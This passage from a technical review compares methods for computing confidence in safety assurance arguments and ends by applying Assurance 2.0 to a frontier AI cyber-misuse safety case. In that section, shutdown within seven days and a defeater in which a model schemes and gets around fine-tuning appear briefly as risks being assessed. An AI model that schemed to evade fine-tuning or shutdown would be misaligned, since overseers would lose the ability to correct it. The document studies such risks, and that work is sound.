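For the construction signs, this gives 0.89. Nešić and colleagues add that if a conclusion can be true without one of its premises, the argument contains an unnecessary premise. That claim is too strong for a system with a fallback. A car that detects a camera fault and hands control back to its driver may remain safe, but its developers need to argue that the camera usually works. The lower limit is still a sensible default until they have evidence that the fallback works.

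### Following confidence through a whole diagram

In May 2026, Herd and colleagues extended conditional deduction to every support link in a GSN diagram. For each link, an assessor gives one opinion on the conclusion assuming the premise is true and another assuming the premise is false. These two opinions form the link's warrant, the stated justification for the inference. Engineers can explain a warrant in words or support it with a separate argument.

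If a conclusion has several premises, the assessor combines the opinions on those premises before applying the warrant. Subjective logic has a form of multiplication for premises that must all be true and a related operation for premises of which only one needs to be true. Fusion combines several sources of evidence about the same claim.

In the worked example, the top goal G1 requires both G2 and G3. G2 has two independent sources of support, G4 and G5, but G5 has no evidence yet. G3 is true if either of two alternative safety measures works, and G6 and G7 each cover one of them. Evidence items Sn1 to Sn3 support G4, G6 and G7. Every warrant gives its conclusion a belief of 0.95 and an uncommitted mass of 0.05 if the premise is true, and complete disbelief if the premise is false.

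| Element | Support | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sn1 | Input | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sn2 | Input | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sn3 | Input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| G4 | Sn1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| G5 | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G6 | Sn2 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| G7 | Sn3 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| G2 | G4 fused with G5 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| G3 | G6 or G7 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| G1, given A1 | G2 and G3 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

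For G4, the first step gives the same result as the belief-function formula, 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. For G3, the belief that at least one safety measure works is 1 − 0.24 × 0.43 = 0.90, which the warrant reduces to 0.85. The methods differ at the top of the argument, where multiplying the beliefs in G2, G3 and the warrant gives 0.66, but subjective logic gives 0.74 because its multiplication uses the base rates to turn some of the uncommitted mass into belief.

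Even if all three items of evidence have a belief of 1, belief in G1 only reaches 0.86, because each inference between the evidence and G1 adds some doubt. With no evidence, G1 is completely uncommitted. The result therefore depends heavily on the warrants. Even this small diagram needs two opinions for each of its six support steps. Herd and colleagues used the same pair for all six, and they acknowledge that larger arguments would need a structured procedure for obtaining these opinions.

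Herd and colleagues call it conservative to fully disbelieve a conclusion whose premise is false, but doing so can misrepresent what went wrong. If the disbelief of 0.30 in Sn3 reflects evidence that the safety measure does not work, the same disbelief in G7 is reasonable. But if it reflects evidence that the test equipment was faulty, the test provides little evidence about the measure, and the 0.30 in G7 should be uncommitted. Belief in G7 is 0.57 either way, but the team should redesign the measure in the first case and repeat the test in the second.

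The result for G1 also depends on assumption A1. An assessor can keep A1 as a condition and state the conclusion as "G1, given A1", so that everyone who uses the argument can see the assumption. For an unconditional answer, the assessor averages over the cases where A1 is true and where it is false, again using conditional deduction. If A1 is certain, belief in G1 stays at 0.74. Herd and colleagues also tried an opinion on A1 with a belief of 0.6 and a disbelief of 0.3, which lowered confidence in G1. By the formula b × s, belief would fall to 0.44. Once the assessor has averaged out an assumption, the method marks it as used so that nobody discounts for it again higher up in the argument.

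### Evidence shared between branches

The same assumption or data set can support several branches of an argument. Suppose two sub-goals rely on tests in the same simulator. The assessor is 99% confident in each sub-goal if the simulator represents real roads, and 90% confident that it does. If it does not, neither sub-goal has any support. The table shows the supported confidence in the parent goal when the assessor averages over the uncertainty about the simulator separately in each branch, and when the assessor does so once at the top.

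| How the sub-goals support their parent | Simulator averaged out in each branch | Simulator averaged out once |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be true | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Either is enough | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Counting the doubt twice makes the result too cautious when both sub-goals must be true and too confident when either is enough, as in the earlier example of two tests in one simulator. Real arguments contain both patterns, so an assessor cannot assume that ignoring shared evidence gives a cautious result.

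To find such overlaps, the assessor has to trace each item of evidence to its sources, including the data, simulator, labels, tools and people. This is especially important for learned components, because tests with different names often use the same trained network and labelled images. Herd and colleagues accept that evidence often isn't independent, as their operators require, for instance when several metrics come from one data set. They leave a systematic treatment to future work and suggest representing shared sources explicitly. A Bayesian network can do this by linking one variable for the simulator to both branches.

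If nobody has recorded the pedigree, the assessor can still use bounds that hold however the evidence is related. If both sub-goals must be true, the assessor adds their doubts. If either is enough, the assessor takes the higher of the two confidences and gives no credit for the other. With a confidence of 0.891 in each branch, these rules give 0.78 and 0.89, compared with the correct values of 0.88 and 0.90.

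## Whether computed confidence can be trusted

Formulas for combining confidence let an assessor turn many judgements about evidence into one number for the top claim. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but correct arithmetic does not make the number a good reason to put a system into service. Two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that such numbers are good enough for that decision and found very little.

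In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it such as subjective logic, and one used weighted averages. Many of the papers supported their technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer.

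One good example cannot show that a technique works in general, but a bad one is reason to doubt it, so Graydon and Holloway recalculated the published examples and then changed the evidence in them. They kept the original rules and weights as far as possible so that nobody could blame implausible results on unusual settings. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third technique's example did not lend itself to variation.

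### One failed proof among 21 hazards

In a technique by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, the assessor gives each item of evidence a sufficiency, an insufficiency and a remaining uncertainty. These correspond to belief, disbelief and uncommitted mass. The published example had two hazards, and Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21. Formal proofs support the claims that the system eliminates hazards 1 to 20, each with a sufficiency of 0.8. For hazard 21, a fault analysis and a test together give a sufficiency of 0.815. The top claim is that the system eliminates or sufficiently mitigates every identified hazard, and the technique calculates its sufficiency as an average:

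(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Graydon and Holloway then spoiled the evidence in two ways.

| Change to the evidence | Sufficiency for the hazard concerned | Sufficiency for the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 (hazard 20), 0.815 (hazard 21) | 0.801 |
| The proof for hazard 20 used the wrong premises | 0.05 | 0.765 |
| In operation, hazard 21 occurs far more often than allowed | 0.33 | 0.777 |

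The computed values for the top claim hardly change, although in the last row the system's own history contradicts the claim. The technique's inventors did not define a test for accepting an argument, but they rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. All three versions pass by that standard because their uncertainty stays below 0.1.

The result also depends on how engineers divide up the hazards, even when the system and its evidence stay the same. If they describe hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard, the average covers only three claims, and the failed proof brings the sufficiency down to (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815)/3, or 0.555, instead of 0.765. Graydon and Holloway print 0.079, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3, and conclude that the technique would now reject the argument. With the corrected figures, the uncertainty is only 0.075,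 so the technique would still accept the argument despite an insufficiency of 0.37.

### An incomplete hazard list

A second counterexample concerns a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway raised the confidence in the list to 99.9% and got 90.0%. They then lowered it to 0.1%, meaning the assessor is almost certain the developers overlooked a hazard, and still got 86.4%.

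The three results lie on a straight line:

confidence in safety = 0.864 + 0.036 × confidence in the hazard list

So the completeness of the list, on which the whole argument depends, can never change the answer by more than 3.6 percentage points.

### Coherence and inputs

These two failures have different causes. The average over 21 hazards is incoherent if we read it as a probability. The assessor allows a probability of at most 0.10 that the claim about hazard 20 is true, and the claim about every hazard cannot be more probable than that. Averaging makes sense for a failure rate across driving situations, but not for a claim that a single exception would make false.

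The Bayesian network, by contrast, obeys the laws of probability. The fault is in its inputs, which imply that a system with an incomplete hazard list has an 86.4% probability of being safe. An expert would be unlikely to defend that figure for a critical system, but it is easy to overlook in a table of conditional probabilities.

A network can also leave out something essential. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems that have the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. In one, the most severe failure is the rarest, and in the other it is the most common, which makes the second system about a million times riskier. A network from the SERENE project computes the same safety for both systems because it treats frequency and severity as separate variables.

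Meaningful inputs are hard to obtain even when the structure is right. Nair, Walkinshaw, Kelly and de la Vara assess a hazard log with a questionnaire on whether someone other than the log's developer checked it, whether there are records of who attended the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who are known to be incompetent but work independently and attended every workshop. All the answers would still be favourable, because records showing that the engineers are incompetent count as information on the staff's competence.

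The amount of input is another problem. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng's technique needs nine probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities for each step of reasoning, and a full safety argument may have thousands of steps. None of the fifteen papers gives substantial evidence that experts can supply such figures reliably. Few explain how to use the result, so a reader who sees "80% confidence" cannot tell whether that is ample or far too little.

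### Computed confidence and later failures

Even a coherent calculation with carefully chosen inputs might not predict how systems behave. Graydon and Holloway propose a historical study to check whether accidents are rarer among systems with high computed confidence. If accidents are no rarer among these systems, they argue, the technique is not measuring confidence. They add that such a study would be difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. They report no such study, and neither do the later papers that respond to their criticism. It is therefore an open question whether computed confidence is calibrated, meaning that claims with 90% confidence turn out to be true about 90% of the time.

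To show that claims with a computed confidence of 99% are true at least 99% of the time, researchers would need about 300 such claims (by the rule of three), all of which turned out to be true. Checking a claim of "fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands" takes about 3,000 failure-free demands per system, or about 900,000 for all 300 claims.

The existing experiments test whether a technique matches people's judgement or wins their approval, which is easier than testing whether the confidence it computes is accurate. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of simple arguments. When a student judged the same argument twice, the answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1.0 steps on a verbal scale, and the technique's results differed from the students' answers by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had also used the same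 answers to set the technique's parameters. Agreement with students also shows only that the technique imitates their judgement, which may be wrong. Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts after presenting their own technique. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none of them had data on its accuracy.

Researchers could at least check whether different people get similar results for the same argument, and whether two acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar confidence. Graydon and Holloway consider passing the first check necessary but not sufficient, since a technique that always gives "medium" would pass.

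### Leaving out the numbers

One response to the criticism is to stop calculating confidence. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, a paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL), Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) report the objections that numerical methods are hard to interpret and seem to give inconsistent results, but do not judge whether these objections are right. Their own concern is that a number does not show how strong the knowledge behind it is, and that the formulas do not pass this information up the argument.

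They therefore label each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which means that the evidence points clearly in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and method are trustworthy. Each step of reasoning also has a justification. If the justification is true, the conclusion gets the label of the premises. Otherwise, the conclusion is labelled uncertain.

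Their example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs and is supposed to be as good as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Tests show that it finds cracks about as often as experts looking at the same photographs. But nobody has ruled out that experts would find more cracks by inspecting the real structure. The comparison with photographs is therefore not yet justified, and the top claim remains uncertain however good the test results are.

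The same rule easily handles the incomplete hazard list. If nobody can show that the list is complete, the safety claim is uncertain, whatever the developers have done about hazards A and B. Hafver and colleagues say they could turn their rule into a probability formula, which would give about 50% here, but they warn against it because the figure would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

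The drawback is that a single uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain, so an argument with one small gap gets the same label as one with fifty. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument with open uncertainties. A greater weakness, which the method shares with verbal grades, is that it cannot show how small doubts accumulate. Its inventors have also not yet tested it on real cases.

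### Why 15 out of 29 is not a probability

Another approach is to measure progress by the doubts that engineers have removed. It comes from eliminative induction, the idea that a claim gains support as people rule out the ways it could be false. For a safety argument, engineers list the doubts, called defeaters, and try to resolve them one by one.

fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, a page from a Bavarian research institute about its AutoFOCUS software, shows a top goal marked 15/29. This means that the engineers have ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters, after the software has weighted and added up the counts from the goals below. It is tempting to read the fraction as 52% confidence.

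That reading fails because the fraction does not reflect how likely the 14 remaining doubts are to be justified. Suppose the doubts are independent and any one of them, if justified, would make the claim false. The fraction is 15/29 however likely the doubts are, but the probability that the claim survives all 14 is 0.99¹⁴, or 87%, if each has a 1% chance of being justified, 49% if each has a 5% chance, and 0.006% if each has an even chance.

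The fraction also changes with the wording of the list. If the engineers split one resolved doubt into ten smaller ones, 15/29 becomes 24/38, or 63%. If they split an unresolved doubt instead, it becomes 15/38, or 39%. The count of 29 leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of.

The software then converts the counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With the usual formula of subjective logic and a prior weight of two, 15 resolved and 14 open doubts (defeaters) give a belief of 0.48, a disbelief of 0.45 and an uncertainty of 0.06. This treats an open doubt as evidence against the claim. fortiss explains that uncertainty falls as the total number of doubts rises, so engineers who recorded ten times as many doubts and resolved the same share would appear to know more.

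A list of open defeaters is still very useful for deciding what to investigate next, but it is less clear how much confidence engineers should gain from resolving one. If an assessor had not thought of the doubt before, refuting it may only restore the confidence it took away, whereas refuting it should raise confidence if the assessor had already allowed for undiscovered problems of that kind.

### Logic first, probability afterwards

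Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, keeps numerical confidence but gives it a smaller role. Developers first build an argument in which each conclusion follows from the claims below it. They and their reviewers then search for defeaters. They must refute each one, change the system or the argument to address it, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The aim is indefeasibility, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Assessors calculate confidence only after the defeaters have been dealt with.

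Evidence has to pass a test of its own. High confidence in a claim after a test does not show that the test was any good, because the assessor may have been confident beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false. One measure that they use, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

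The following made-up tests lead to almost the same confidence.

| Test | Confidence before | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.954 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.947 |

Test A provides almost no evidence of safety, because most unsafe systems would pass it too. Test B provides strong evidence, although the final confidence is slightly lower than with Test A.

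Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this order protects Assurance 2.0 from the NASA counterexamples. Nobody would accept the claim about hazard 20 after seeing that its proof was faulty, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average. An assessor with 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would also have to reject the argument. If someone did the calculation anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply the 90% confidence in the handling of hazards A and B by the confidence in the list. The result is 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and about 0.1% if it is 0.1%.

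The reply about the hazard list is convincing. The reply about the 21 hazards relies on reviewers, rather than the formula, to catch a weak claim, since Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their new calculation is also not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. Relying on reviewers is reasonable when the weakness is obvious, but it helps less when they accept a claim with some hesitation. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are useful in this second case, because logic alone cannot express that one accepted claim is less certain than another.

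They also reject the complaint that the result depends on how engineers divide the hazards. In their view, a good argument divides naturally, and if engineers split a test campaign into ten parts, each part deserves less confidence than the whole. That is true of splitting evidence, but splitting a claim can still raise an average, because confidence that a system eliminates one hazard can never be lower than confidence that it eliminates that hazard and nine others.

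Numbers can help or harm a decision, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried about the rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic. Assurance 2.0 is a sensible way to reduce the danger of relying on such estimates. However, its central judgement, that no remaining doubt could change the decision, has been checked against later accidents no more than the computed numbers have.

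### Applying Assurance 2.0 to a frontier AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and five co-authors in a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, applies the method to an argument about cyber misuse. The top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In one branch, the claim is that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. A further claim is that no past attack of a new kind caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. The details are hypothetical, so the exercise tests only the method.

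The argument needs probabilities that nobody can look up, such as the probability that managers would switch off a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts and told each to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers changed little between rounds.

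Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and had known answers. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on these questions, although its probabilities were less extreme. Calibration alone is not hard to achieve, because a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of "yes" would also be well calibrated.

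They then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters were to hold. Seven received between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the defeater that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning, received 19%. Across ten repetitions, the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues regard this consistency as an advantage, but copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes. Repeating the procedure therefore measures only how stable the model's answers are. Most of these defeaters, unlike the Metaculus questions, have no known answer to check against.

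For the seven-day claim, they assumed confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the evidence for detection, revision and shutdown. Once they included the side-claims that connect the evidence to the argument, the product method gave about 0.2 and the sum of doubts gave zero. Reaching 95% would take about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, and the argument is only a fragment of a much larger case. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgements about uncertain future events.

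The rules of Assurance 2.0 would have stopped the exercise even earlier. One defeater is that attackers can exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. Barrett and colleagues think it probably holds, which would leave the top claim unsupported, and they continued only by assuming the remaining doubt was minor. They also found that the method has no threshold for how strong evidence must be and no procedure for assessing the risk from remaining doubts. That risk is especially hard to estimate for new kinds of attack, because nobody knows in advance what they will look like. Monitoring after release is the obvious remedy, but the developer must then argue that it would recognise unfamiliar attacks.

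Experienced practitioners have similar reservations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical confidence, and only one had a positive view.

They still recommend that developers use techniques such as Assurance 2.0 as AI systems become more capable, because assessing confidence improves the safety case even if the final number is unreliable. They suggest investigating the defeaters that are most likely to hold and easiest to check first. They also call for common guidelines on assessing confidence, and for outside reviewers whose task is to find flaws. A company that writes a safety case for its own product wants the product to be safe, and may choose and interpret evidence to support that conclusion. In one case they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident.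 One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.
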